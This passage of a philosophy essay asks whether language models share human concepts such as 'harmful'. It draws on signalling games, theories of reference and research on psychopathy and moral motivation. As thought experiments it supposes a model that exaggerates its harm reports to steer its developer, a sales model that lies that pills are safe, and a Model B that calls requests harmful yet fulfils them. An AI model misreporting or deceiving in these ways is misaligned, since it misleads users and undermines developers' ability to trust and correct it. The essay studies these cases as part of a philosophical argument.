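The language model can send any message without penalty, and the developer can't check whether it is true. If the developer believed every report, the language model would exaggerate by b to get the level of caution that maximized its payoff. The developer would expect this and discount the reports. Exact reports would therefore not be credible, but the language model can credibly report which of several ranges θ falls in, as long as it never gains by naming the wrong one.

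Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows how to find the ranges. On hearing a range, the developer chooses the caution level in the middle of it. When θ is exactly on the border between two ranges, the language model must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. This works only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The largest possible number is

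N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2·√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At a bias of 0.01, the developer can tell at most seven messages apart. At 0.05 it's three, and at 0.25 it's one, so the developer learns nothing.

With a bias of 0.05, the borders between the three ranges fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The language model could call requests "mildly harmful", "harmful" or "very harmful", but "very harmful" would cover more than half the scale. Reports of severe harm are the vaguest because the developer has the most reason to suspect them of exaggeration.

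So communication doesn't require identical motives, but it gets coarser as motives diverge and can stop altogether. This limit assumes a single direct message from a sender that chooses its words purely for their effect, and relaxing those assumptions can allow more communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that if messages are sometimes accidentally garbled, some communication is possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, because the developer reacts less strongly to any one message. They also describe other economists' work in which the sender is penalized for lying. If the scale of harm had no upper limit, such a sender could reveal everything it knew.

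That last result suggests that honesty could partly substitute for shared aims. A language model might not care about harm at all and still have a firm tendency to report it accurately, as seems true of Model B. If it had no such tendency and didn't mind what the developer did, it would neither gain nor lose by labelling accurately. Wolitzky raises a similar worry about senders whose preferences don't depend on the facts, because even the slightest preference for one outcome could start to determine what they say. Model B's labels are therefore dependable only if something other than an interest in the outcome, such as a trained habit, keeps them accurate.

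### Communication as a means of aligning values

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, uses similar ideas to argue that AI systems must be able to communicate in language to reliably share human values in complex settings. He compares developers and AI systems to what economists call principals and agents. A principal, such as a homeowner, gets an agent, such as an estate agent, to act for her. The agent may want a quick sale while she wants a high price. But in economists' standard model, if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that made him do exactly what she would have done herself.

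Conversely, LaCroix argues, shared aims aren't enough. Suppose the principal thinks of a number and both players win a prize if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing, but the agent will probably guess wrong because he lacks information. LaCroix concludes that the basic problem in aligning values is a lack of information. Complex tasks require a lot of information, and language can convey it in as much detail as anyone needs because speakers can combine words in endless ways. Watching what people do is a poor substitute, since many different sets of values would explain the same behaviour.

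LaCroix seems right that shared aims aren't enough, and the point applies to developers who hope that a well-meaning model will work out what they want. His claim that conflicting aims matter less is harder to accept. The contract works only if the principal can enforce it, and he grants that the economic model is an idealisation. Sobel and Crawford's result is a further difficulty, because language can close the information gap only if each side can believe the other, and this requires their aims to be fairly close already (or one of them to be honest for some other reason). Language alone can't align a developer and a model, though they could perhaps build up alignment gradually, starting from topics on which they have no conflict.

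LaCroix thinks that language models' outputs are literally meaningless and that people read meaning into them, so he doesn't hold the coordination view about current systems. But he says his argument requires no more than a functional understanding of language, at least for some kinds of misalignment. His argument gives developers a reason to want good coordination with models, whether or not coordination gives a model's words their meaning.

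### A liar has to share the meaning

A speaker can use a word competently even when its answers tell us nothing. Suppose a company that makes slimming pills trains a model to sell them, and the model has data showing that the pills damage the liver. A user asks whether they are harmful, and the model says no. The lie works only because the user takes "harmful" in its ordinary sense and the model exploits that. If the model had meant "bad for sales", its answer might have been true and the user would simply have misunderstood it. A user who sees through the sales pitch learns nothing from the answer, but he still knows what it means. Crawford and Sobel's result would seem to show that competence requires similar motives only if competence depended on how much a speaker's words told us.

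Sobel and Crawford's result therefore concerns how much a receiver can learn from a biased sender, not what the sender's words mean. Real liars use words that already have a meaning, but messages in models of this type often start out with none. Blume and colleagues point out that the notion of deception has no content in their model, because a message means only what the sender's strategy makes it mean.

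This reply means the coordination theorist has to explain why the lying model counts as competent, even though its answers don't fit the facts or what an honest speaker would say. The natural solution is to consider more than the model's answers when judging fit. The model interprets the user's question correctly, anticipates what the user will infer, and would presumably use "harmful" accurately in a private report to the company. But if almost everyone lied about what was harmful, hearers would stop relying on the word, and Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust would collapse. So the coordination view may require the community as a whole to be honest, or to share the interests that sustain honesty, without requiring either of every speaker.

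### Harmful, or what raters would mark harmful?

A more serious objection comes from Kripke's reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. All his past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a made-up operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. His past answers therefore don't make it true that he meant addition. Neither does any rule he recites to himself, because the words of the rule can also be interpreted in more than one way.

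LaCroix notes that working out someone's values from their behaviour is effectively the same problem. If a language model has agreed with its developers about every request so far, its use of "harmful" fits both "what is in fact harmful" and "what raters would mark harmful". The two differ when raters are wrong. Suppose a user asks about cleaning a kitchen with a new solvent that raters believe is safe but that causes nerve damage. The advice is harmful, but raters would mark it harmless. This objection would arise even for a model that had never made a mistake, so it is separate from measured failures on unfamiliar cases.

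In *New Solutions, Old Problems*, Malcomson discusses a related "Novelty Problem" for theories on which conventions fix meanings. The problem is to explain how a convention could determine what an innovative use of a word means. Malcomson thinks Lewis's own account fails because of it.

Any answer depends on what "stable" means. If it means only that a model and its developers have agreed for a long time, the objection succeeds, because a long record of agreement fits both interpretations. Requiring that they would also agree on new cases, whether or not those cases ever arise, helps but isn't enough. If the developers share the raters' false belief about the solvent, they and the model would all agree that it is harmless and all be wrong, as people once were about lead paint.

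A better proposal is that coordination is stable if it survives the discovery of mistakes. Suppose a user tells the model that raters marked a solvent harmless, and that several people who used it have lost feeling in their hands. If the model replies that the solvent is harmless because raters marked it so, it is tracking raters, but if it says that the raters must have been mistaken, it is using "harmful" as other people do. Leighton's conditions for treating a claim as about the world have the same effect. People must be able to challenge the claim, speakers must withdraw it when it turns out to be wrong, and observations and measurements must be able to count against it.

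Kripke's sceptic can respond that perhaps the model instead means "what raters would mark harmful if they knew about the injuries". The coordination theorist can test this with a case in which the raters know about the injuries but don't care, because all the injured people live in a distant country. If the model treats this indifference as a reason to distrust the raters, it isn't using even their informed verdicts as its standard. Each time the sceptic proposes a standard that people would recognise as mistaken in some case, the coordination theorist can ask whether the model also rejects that standard's verdict in that case.

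Stable coordination may not eliminate every alternative meaning of "harmful." Some made-up standard might differ from harm only in cases where no evidence or argument would lead anyone to correct themselves. The coordination theorist could say that "harmful" has no definite meaning in such cases. But then there could be no undiscoverable mistakes about harm, which many people will find hard to accept. Or she could say that words refer to whichever candidate meaning is simpler or more natural, but then coordination isn't enough on its own.

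The objection isn't specific to language models, since people's use of "harmful" is finite too. It also affects rival theories. A defender of shared criteria has to explain what makes harm the speaker's criterion, rather than some strange standard that has given the same verdicts so far. Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, something close to the coordination view, that we accept someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and that no deeper fact about her makes this correct. A coordination theorist who wants to allow that whole communities can be wrong needs to add a role for correction to this account.

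### Where this leaves Models A to D

Model A's perfect record on 100 cases is not enough to make it competent, because it could be tracking what raters would say. The coordination view counts it as competent if it would also correct itself as people do when raters turn out to be wrong, even if its underlying standard is quite different from its developers'.

Model B does as well as A in the signalling game, because the developer does the acting and B only has to supply the label. Users can rely on its warnings too. If B labels a gas harmful, they can open a window. But when a colleague says that it would be wrong to send an email, we expect her not to send it, and B would send it anyway. Whether B is fully coordinated with people who use "wrong" depends on whether a speaker's own actions have to fit, or only its verdicts, inferences and responses to correction. The coordination view doesn't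 settle this by itself, so someone who thinks that moral words require motivation could accept the view and add action to the list of responses that have to fit. The case for adding it is weaker for "harmful", which has a looser link with action.

Model C shows why responses to correction matter so much. If ten of the 100 test cases were harmful, a model that called everything harmless would agree with the developers on 90 of them, five more than C does. But that model could not respond to arguments about motorcycles or consent, while C answers objections or revises its judgments. Users and developers can therefore argue productively with C about climbing, and on the coordination view this is good evidence that they mean the same thing. The view is less clear about disagreements that argument couldn't resolve, because it doesn't specify how much permanent disagreement is compatible with competence.

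Model D is competent from its first reply, since it would go on to use the word, accept corrections and draw inferences just as A does. Before that reply, it has never coordinated with anybody. *Convention for One* argues that a solitary person can coordinate with herself by settling on arbitrary habits that her future self will follow, but D hasn't done even that. If competence requires actual coordination, D acquires it during its first conversation, whereas D is competent as soon as it exists if dispositions that would produce coordination are enough. The proposal that coordination must survive the discovery of mistakes, including those nobody has yet discovered, already relies on how speakers would respond, so a coordination theorist who accepts it should probably say that D was competent all along.

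## Whether a language model can belong to the practice

A parrot that says "harmful" and a language model both learned the word from English speakers. On the coordination view, the important difference is that the model can go on to use the word well. The connectedness view needs a further explanation, because the link that training creates between a model and human speakers might matter no more than the parrot's. Models A, B and C share their developers' concept of harm only if a language model can stand in relation R, which ties different uses of a word together.

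Philosophers have described several relations that might do this. They usually had people in mind, and often only names.

### Intending to use a word as others do

On Kripke's account of names, a chain of speakers can pass on "Napoleon" only if each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

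Steffen Koch thinks that language models can refer to Napoleon without having any intentions. Green sets out and criticises Koch's argument in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. According to Koch, a chain needs some mechanism that keeps a speaker's later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. In people this mechanism is an intention, while in a language model it is the design, because engineers build the model to apply words in the same way as the texts it learned from.

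Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as people. Models learn by representing pieces of text as points in a mathematical space, using statistics about where those pieces occur, and people don't seem to learn like that. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model without perception can't do. But Koch's argument probably doesn't require models to use words in just the same way. A woman blind from birth doesn't use "red" as sighted people do, yet when she says that London buses are red, she is talking about the same colour.

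Green also worries that Koch gives up on intentions too easily. If someone mentioned Obama several times and then told us she hadn't meant to refer to anybody, we would start to doubt that she had been talking about the former president.

Green's own argument avoids the issue. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Suppose I know no Swahili except that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" is a verb. If I say "Mbwa anabweka", my words mean that the dog barks, even though I don't know what they mean. If dust happened to settle on a worktop in the shape of those letters, it would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the pattern arose. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

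This argument is hard to resist, but it doesn't show that language models are semantically competent. My Swahili sentence is about dogs, yet I don't have the concept that Swahili speakers express by "mbwa", or at least I don't know that I do. If someone replied that it wasn't a dog, I wouldn't know what we disagreed about. Green deliberately leaves open whether language models understand what they write. Even if a model's sentence "that request is harmful" is about harm, his argument doesn't show that the model understands it any better than I understand my Swahili sentence.

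Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that the sentence is even about harm. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a speaker's intentions are needed to settle what her words mean, and that language models don't have the right ones. In their main example, a woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and naturally thinks she means that kind of bat. But most of us would judge that what Sita said is false. Her intention matters more than the most sensible interpretation of her words.

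"Harmful" often leaves open who would be harmed and over what period, even though it doesn't have two unrelated meanings. If a model calls a divorce harmful, the word alone doesn't determine whether the harm is to the children or to the couple, or whether it lasts for a year or for good. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that any string of letters could have meant countless different things, so something about the speaker has to determine which language's conventions she is following.

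They require only implicit intentions, which needn't be conscious. An implicit intention, in their sense, is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, as when Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They argue, for several reasons, that language models lack even these. The software that prepares text for a model cuts it into tokens, which needn't be meaningful units. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. And training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions the model has are intentions to predict tokens.

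The point about numerical codes is true only of the first step in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the network starts with one list of numbers for each word, then repeatedly recalculates the list using the surrounding words. "Bank" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about fishing than in one about mortgages. If those numbers help determine what the model writes next, they look quite like the connections that Hattiangadi and Schoubye call implicit intentions.

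They could reply that the numbers still only represent patterns in text. To support this, they imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else is the same, including the statistics of the text, a model trained on the community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours. So nothing inside the model seems to depend on what the words mean.

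An externalist, who thinks that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker, can accept all this. Bert and his counterpart have the same dispositions, but "arthritis" refers to different conditions when each uses it because their communities use the word differently. Similarly, the two models' words could differ in meaning because the texts they learned from have different histories. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that history matters. But they think, as Kripke did, that a speaker can inherit a word's history only by intending, at least implicitly, to defer to earlier speakers. The dispute is therefore about whether a speaker can inherit that history without such an intention.

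### Borrowing a word and copying it

Grindrod thinks that a language model's words would have meaning even if the model had no intentions. He argues that we should judge its outputs by theories of how words get their meanings, not theories of how thoughts do. Unlike thoughts, words belong to a language that usually existed before the speaker. People may have needed intentions to set up the language's conventions, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs intentions to use it now.

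Grindrod applies two theories of this kind. Gareth Evans, who gave the example of "Madagascar", thought that each name goes with a practice in which people collect information about its bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add new information. Consumers only store and use what producers have supplied, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. We're all consumers of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every word they use. They have plainly stored a lot of the information that goes with each word, since they can state it, rephrase it and expand on it.

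Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to explain how an ambiguous name refers to one thing on a given occasion. Grindrod drops this requirement. He mentions another philosopher's proposal that later conversation can settle what a word referred to earlier. If a model calls a novel harmful and, when asked how, talks about distressed readers rather than the publisher's sales, its answer may settle what it meant. This is plausible if the model's own later remarks settle the meaning, but less plausible if hearers can settle it by themselves, because Sita's hearers couldn't make her sentence true by misunderstanding it.

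Ruth Millikan, who proposed the other theory, argues that words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Hearers who heed warnings that something is harmful tend to avoid getting hurt, so speakers have a reason to keep giving such warnings. A new use of "harmful" has the function of helping hearers avoid harm if it copies earlier uses and exists partly because they performed that function. The speaker needn't be thinking about the function, and the new use may fail to perform it. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the word "harmful", the marks have no meaning, because the word's usefulness plays no part in explaining them.

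Grindrod argues that to predict well where a word will occur, a language model must pick up on what leads writers to use it. For "harmful", this would include the fact that writers were often describing things that injure people. The word's usefulness therefore helps to explain why the model produces it. This wouldn't be true of a very simple program that looks only at the previous word, because its analysis would be too shallow. There is presumably no sharp line between the two programs, so on this account meaningful use may be a matter of degree. Grindrod also accepts that a word's function explains a model's output in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past usage, and that this needs more investigation.

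### From predicting words to representing harm

The connectedness view is about sharing concepts, which is not quite the same as producing meaningful outputs. Patrick Butlin, whose view Grindrod discusses, argues that a pure language model can't have our concepts but that a chatbot might.

Butlin's argument is based on the theory that what a system represents depends on what it is for. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was for continuing text. This required it to represent facts about words, such as which ones tend to follow "skin", but not facts about skin. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on one trivia test without being shown examples. Butlin thinks this is because true sentences are common in its training text, and he would expect it to repeat popular misconceptions too. People can use a language model for other things, but he thinks only the functions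 that guided its construction count, just as using a chair to prop open a door doesn't make it a doorstop.

A chatbot built to advise patients, by contrast, has to work out what is wrong with someone and recommend treatment, and it will usually succeed only if it represents their symptoms accurately. So it has a use for representations of rashes, not just of the word "rash". For these representations to count as concepts, the chatbot must also be able to recombine them. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a wrist is itchy, it must be able to represent that the ankle is itchy and the wrist is swollen.

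Butlin then uses social externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on how other people use our words, to explain how the chatbot could have the same concepts as its patients. He describes three ways in which this could happen:

- The chatbot could defer to people who know better. If it called a drawing in marker pen a tattoo and a user corrected it, it would change how it used "tattoo".
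- It could treat its own thoughts and its patients' words as obviously about the same thing, and so join the Schroeters' representational tradition.
- It could use patients as instruments. If it went into a certain internal state whenever somebody reported a headache, that state would track headaches, even though the chatbot had never had one.

A language model has never had a headache, and Butlin treats this as an extreme case of the incomplete understanding that we all have of many things. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, but she learned English well enough to write books, and it would be odd to insist that she didn't understand "red". If Butlin is right, a model can have the concept of harm without having suffered any.

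Current assistants resemble Butlin's chatbots more than they resemble GPT-3, because developers train them to help people and to avoid harming them. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that human feedback about whether answers are true can give a model the function of getting facts about the world right. Grindrod finds this unconvincing. He points out that models owe most of their impressive abilities to pretraining, so it would be strange if a fairly marginal later step determined whether they have meaningful states.

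This seems less strange if we think of a sniffer dog. Its nose is just as good before training as after, but its sitting down next to a suitcase only means that there are explosives inside once it has been trained. A brief period of training can give an old ability a new function. This is especially plausible for "harmful", since avoiding harm is one of the main aims of the later training. The scores come from raters, who make mistakes, but on Butlin's theory a system's function depends on what its makers were trying to achieve. If they were trying to build a model that avoids harm, and not just one that pleases raters, its representations could be about harm.

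### How things seem to a model

The Schroeters' own relation may be the hardest for a model to satisfy. It rests on apparent de jure sameness, the impression that two thoughts are obviously about the same thing. If this impression must be conscious, a model can stand in R only if it has conscious impressions, and nobody knows whether it does.

But the Schroeters suggest that unconscious mechanisms produce the impression by filing information together. If the filing is what matters, we can ask whether a model does something similar. Suppose a user writes that a glue is harmful to cats, then asks whether it is safe to mend a cat's bowl with it. A model that warns against using the glue has automatically applied what the user said about harm to its own judgement, without first checking that they both mean the same thing. Transformers are at least well suited to this, because they process each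 word using earlier ones, including the user's.

A developer's lasting beliefs connect her use of a word today with her use last year, but a model without memory of past conversations is connected to its past use only by what training left in its network. That connection is probably enough, since people also forget nearly all the conversations in which they learned their words.

It is less clear that pretraining by itself links a model to other speakers in the way the Schroeters describe. When pretraining starts, the network has no thoughts about harm, so it can't take its own thoughts and a writer's to be about the same thing. But even if pretraining doesn't count, Models A, B and C could still join the practice as Model D might, by picking up the word from a user. So on the connectedness view, whether a model shares our concept depends less on how it was trained than on whether it can pick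 up a topic from somebody else and keep track of it. If language models can't do this, none of the four shares our concept.

### Words without a naming ceremony

Since nobody named wrongness as somebody once named Napoleon, theories designed for names need some adjustment before they can apply to moral words.

The adjustment is hardest for theories on which a word refers to whatever caused the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss one such principle, from earlier work by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, on which an AI system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. This works well for the mathematician Peano, since he is ultimately responsible for much of what people write about him. But the main causes of what people write about wrongness might be their upbringing, their religion and their feelings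 of disgust, and "wrong" doesn't refer to any of those. Koch extends his argument from names to words for natural and social kinds, which might cover "harmful" if harm is such a kind. But Green notes that Koch doesn't consider words that don't work by referring. If expressivists are right, "wrong" could be one of them.

Evans's theory fits some moral words better than others. "Harmful" has something like producers, such as nurses who treat burns and toxicologists who test solvents, but it's much less obvious who has direct access to wrongness. People mostly change each other's minds about what is wrong by drawing comparisons and pointing out consequences, as Model C does when it argues about motorcycles. Grindrod accepts that a consumer with enough influence could change a practice. A language model might therefore be closer to a full participant in arguments about what is wrong than in reports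 of what is red, unless moral insight requires having something to lose or caring about people who do.

Millikan's theory is the easiest to extend to moral words, because a word can be useful without anyone having named anything. "Wrong" might survive because it discourages people from mistreating each other. Model B's use of the word would then have that function, even though it doesn't discourage B. But Grindrod sets expressive meaning aside, so he still has to explain what the word contributes if it doesn't describe an act. Green's argument applies to moral words unchanged, since we can use "wrong" grammatically whatever it means. The objection from missing intentions also applies unchanged, because "good" can mean morally good or merely good for some purpose.

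Moral words may need their own theory of meaning. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, suggest that names, connectives and moral vocabulary might each get their meanings by a different mechanism. They also suggest that the facts that fix meanings might be different for AI systems than for people, and that AI systems might have contents we have no words for. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk.

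Only some facts can fix a meaning. Having quartz crystals in one corner doesn't make a rock mean that it's snowing. To work out which facts can fix a meaning, Cappelen and Dever propose that we look at what contents are for. Causal chains can fix what names refer to, for example, because we use names to pass on information about distant people and things. Similarly, we might ask which facts about a model would let its word "harmful" do what ours does, such as help people avoid injury.

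Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An AI system without our concept of harm couldn't follow exactly that law. But it might have another concept tied to facts about human flourishing, which we could use instead. This would give developers much of what they want without shared meaning. Still, it isn't obvious that we should expect a language model to have such an exotic concept. It learned "harmful" from human writing and uses it in conversation with people who correct it, so a claim that it means something else would need support from how it uses the word. Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien meanings are possible.

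### English speakers or developers

If a language model can join a practice, the most optimistic view is that pretraining alone connects it to everybody's. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that a society's text is a good model of its shared system of meanings, including its history and contradictions. They conclude that a language model that has learned from this text has "already grasped morality in concept" before anyone tries to align it with particular values. They say that alignment then removes the moral systems already in the model and leaves the idiosyncratic values of the people doing the aligning.

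They use "concept" in an unusual sense, in which the concept of fairness consists of its connections with other things, such as impartiality and reward for effort. A model can plausibly learn many of these connections from text. But that doesn't mean its word "fair" refers to the same thing as ours, and they deny that people who communicate are referring to the same real objects. So their claim doesn't establish that a model shares a concept in the Schroeters' sense, although a model that has absorbed so many people's ways of talking about fairness would easily meet the requirement of congruence.

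Pock and colleagues also acknowledge that cultures with strong oral traditions, and small communities whose ideas never reached the internet, may barely appear in the written record. A model's connection to these groups' moral practice is at best indirect.

Pock and colleagues' complaint about alignment conflates changing a model's opinions about harm with changing what it means by "harm", which the connectedness view treats as separate. Suppose later training leads a model to agree with its developers that advice on climbing without ropes isn't harmful. The model's opinion has changed, but it can still be an opinion about harm, just as a student who adopts her teacher's politics doesn't acquire a new concept of justice. Alignment could therefore narrow a model's moral views, as Pock and colleagues fear, without removing it from the wider practice.

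In its constitution, Anthropic says it generally uses ethical terms in their normal sense, so it is relying on the same practice as everyone else. Counting damage to its own reputation as harm fits ordinary usage, since English speakers naturally say that a false rumour harms a business. How much weight a model should give that harm is a separate question of policy.

Much of the guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec consists of rules about particular conduct. A model can follow a rule against helping someone build a bomb without deciding what counts as harmful, so the rule doesn't give "harmful" a special meaning or depend on its ordinary one. But when developers tell a model to choose the "less harmful" of two responses without further explanation, they have to rely on what it has already learned from other people's use of the word.

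Whether developers rely on a word's ordinary meaning or stipulate one makes a practical difference. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds of deference. We could define a word, "gloobish", to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", which makes deference part of the word's meaning. Or we could pick up the system's word and use it with the system's meaning, in which case deference explains how we got the meaning but isn't part of it. If a model's word "harmful" meant "whatever Anthropic counts as harmful", the model could never correctly say that Anthropic had counted something harmless as harmful. It could if it had picked up the word from people who use it in the ordinary way.

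A published document can't guarantee that training produces the second kind of deference. A company might sincerely intend the ordinary sense and still train a model that treats its developers' verdicts as final. But if Anthropic means by "harmful" what other English speakers mean, it has no special authority over what the word applies to. When Model C tells its developers that they are wrong about climbing, they have to argue with it about climbing, because they can't answer that it has misread their definition.

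## Whether understanding of harm comes apart from motivation

Model C's judgments about climbing differ from its developers', but it acts on them. Model B labels the gas instructions harmful and writes them anyway. Because B is hypothetical, an internalist can reply that nothing like it could exist. Real speakers who made competent moral judgments without being motivated by them would be harder to dismiss. Philosophers have looked for such speakers among psychopathic offenders and people with a particular brain injury, and some language models now seem to be candidates too.

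### Offenders who can tell wrongs from broken rules

In a common test of moral understanding, people judge whether an act would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting isn't. Psychologists call hitting a moral transgression and talking in class a conventional one. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) describes how Blair gave this test to a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths in 1995. They tended to say that every transgression was wrong, whatever the authorities allowed. Blair suspected they wanted to seem reformed so that they would get out early.

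Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, although IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

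Levy thinks that with the new format, the later study in effect tested whether prisoners could predict what normal people would say, whereas Blair had asked them for their own opinions. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will call wrong without sharing its morality. Levy also points out that knowing how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. He reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as we'd expect if prisoners were working out a pattern in other people's judgements. Prisoners with more of the emotional deficits of psychopathy did worse.

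If Levy is right, the study doesn't show that psychopaths have ordinary moral beliefs. But the anthropologist can predict how the community uses "wrong" because she understands the word, and Levy accepts that psychopaths can learn which acts people typically class as wrong. So his objection does little to show that they don't understand what the word means. He also expects that psychopaths with nothing to gain by lying would deny that some moral rules bind them. If so, they would differ from Model B, which accepts that answering is wrong and answers anyway.

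*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate people's own standards from their knowledge of society's. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of social standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in what they know about society's standards and in what they personally accept.

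*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* provides a closer match to Model B. The researchers gave 102 students dilemmas and asked both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Students with more psychopathic traits more often said they would take the utilitarian option, such as sacrificing one person to save several, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. However, the students were only imagining what they would do, and a difference in choice doesn't show that their judgements had no influence on them.

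### Patients who know better and do worse

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are real amoralists. They answer moral questions much as other people do and reason well about them, yet they often behave badly in daily life and don't seem to feel the usual emotions. Roskies thinks these patients refute internalism unless internalists weaken their claim until it is no longer interesting.

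Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not believe what they say. They may reason only hypothetically, accepting that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them, without accepting that either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that hypothetical reasoning alone can't lead anyone to answer "yes" when the question is simply whether it is wrong to sell people. To reach that answer, the patients must take some moral claim to be true. If Cholbi says they only suppose the claim, he has to explain how an injury turned a lifetime of moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

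Cholbi also argues that people typically act in line with their beliefs. Roskies replies that if "typically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed internalism, and if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the patients are exceptions.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, offers an internalist explanation. She thinks the patients form weaker judgements about what they ought to do when they are making decisions. Weaker judgements motivate them less, so they act on their desire for larger or more immediate rewards. On this account, their judgements still motivate them a little, which is all internalism requires. There is also some doubt about whether the patients judge normally. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found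 that they have trouble judging intentions, which we rely on when we forgive accidents and condemn failed attempts to hurt someone.

Cholbi and Roskies agree that the patients' moral concepts are intact, which matters for the question about meaning. They disagree only about belief and motivation. Other internalists suggest that the patients lack these concepts, or use moral words in inverted commas, to report what other people call right or wrong.

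Roskies also proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep or use them. This would explain why people who injure it early in life don't learn moral concepts, while people who injure it later retain theirs. She compares the later patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. If she is right, being motivated to act morally might be part of how humans learn what "wrong" means without being part of its meaning. The patients injured later are therefore an imperfect match for Model B, which never had the motive. They would be a better match for a language model that learned to avoid harm and then lost the tendency.

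### Whether ordinary people would credit John with moral belief

Philosophers' theories may influence how they judge these cases, so some researchers have asked people who aren't philosophers. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopath who hurts and kills people for their money, says he knows this is wrong, and doesn't care. 85% of them said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 online participants, and only 48% agreed. In a group of 40 American students, 50% agreed.

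Björnsson and colleagues also found faults in the original question. In the story, John has no emotional reaction to hurting people, but he could still have some motivation to avoid it. Readers may credit him with understanding because they want to hold a murderer responsible. And internalism is about moral judgement or belief, which might require more than understanding.

They therefore wrote new stories about people who class an act as wrong but clearly have no motivation to avoid it. Their results suggest that most participants thought moral belief requires some link with motivation, though participants were more willing to attribute understanding than belief to the unmotivated people. But Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found little support for the best-known versions of internalism. According to the philosopher Kenneth Shields, people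 lean towards externalism when a story describes the unmotivated person as knowing that the act is wrong.

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* suggests that the answers vary because "believe" is ambiguous. Having a thin belief just means storing something as true, while a thick belief requires more, such as caring about it or acting on it. An earlier study described Karen, whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She still thinks so, but in a physics exam she writes that the earth goes round the sun, because her course taught her that. Nearly half of the participants said that she knows the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it. Participants in the paper's own four experiments judged people who aren't moved by their own evaluations, and their judgments differed depending on whether the question suggested thick or thin belief. The paper concludes that internalists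 are right about thick belief, externalists are right about thin belief, and their dispute is merely verbal.

That seems premature, since philosophers can still disagree about which kind of belief a sincere moral judgement expresses. But Karen's case helps clarify meaning. She can reject what her physics teacher says only because she understands it. Similarly, someone who learned what people call wrong and then dismissed it all would still need to understand the word to know what they were dismissing.

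### Separating harmfulness from refusal inside a model

Researchers can try to change a language model's judgement about harm while changing little else, which nobody can do with a human offender. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2 Instruct, three freely available models whose developers had trained them to help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger systems may be organised differently.

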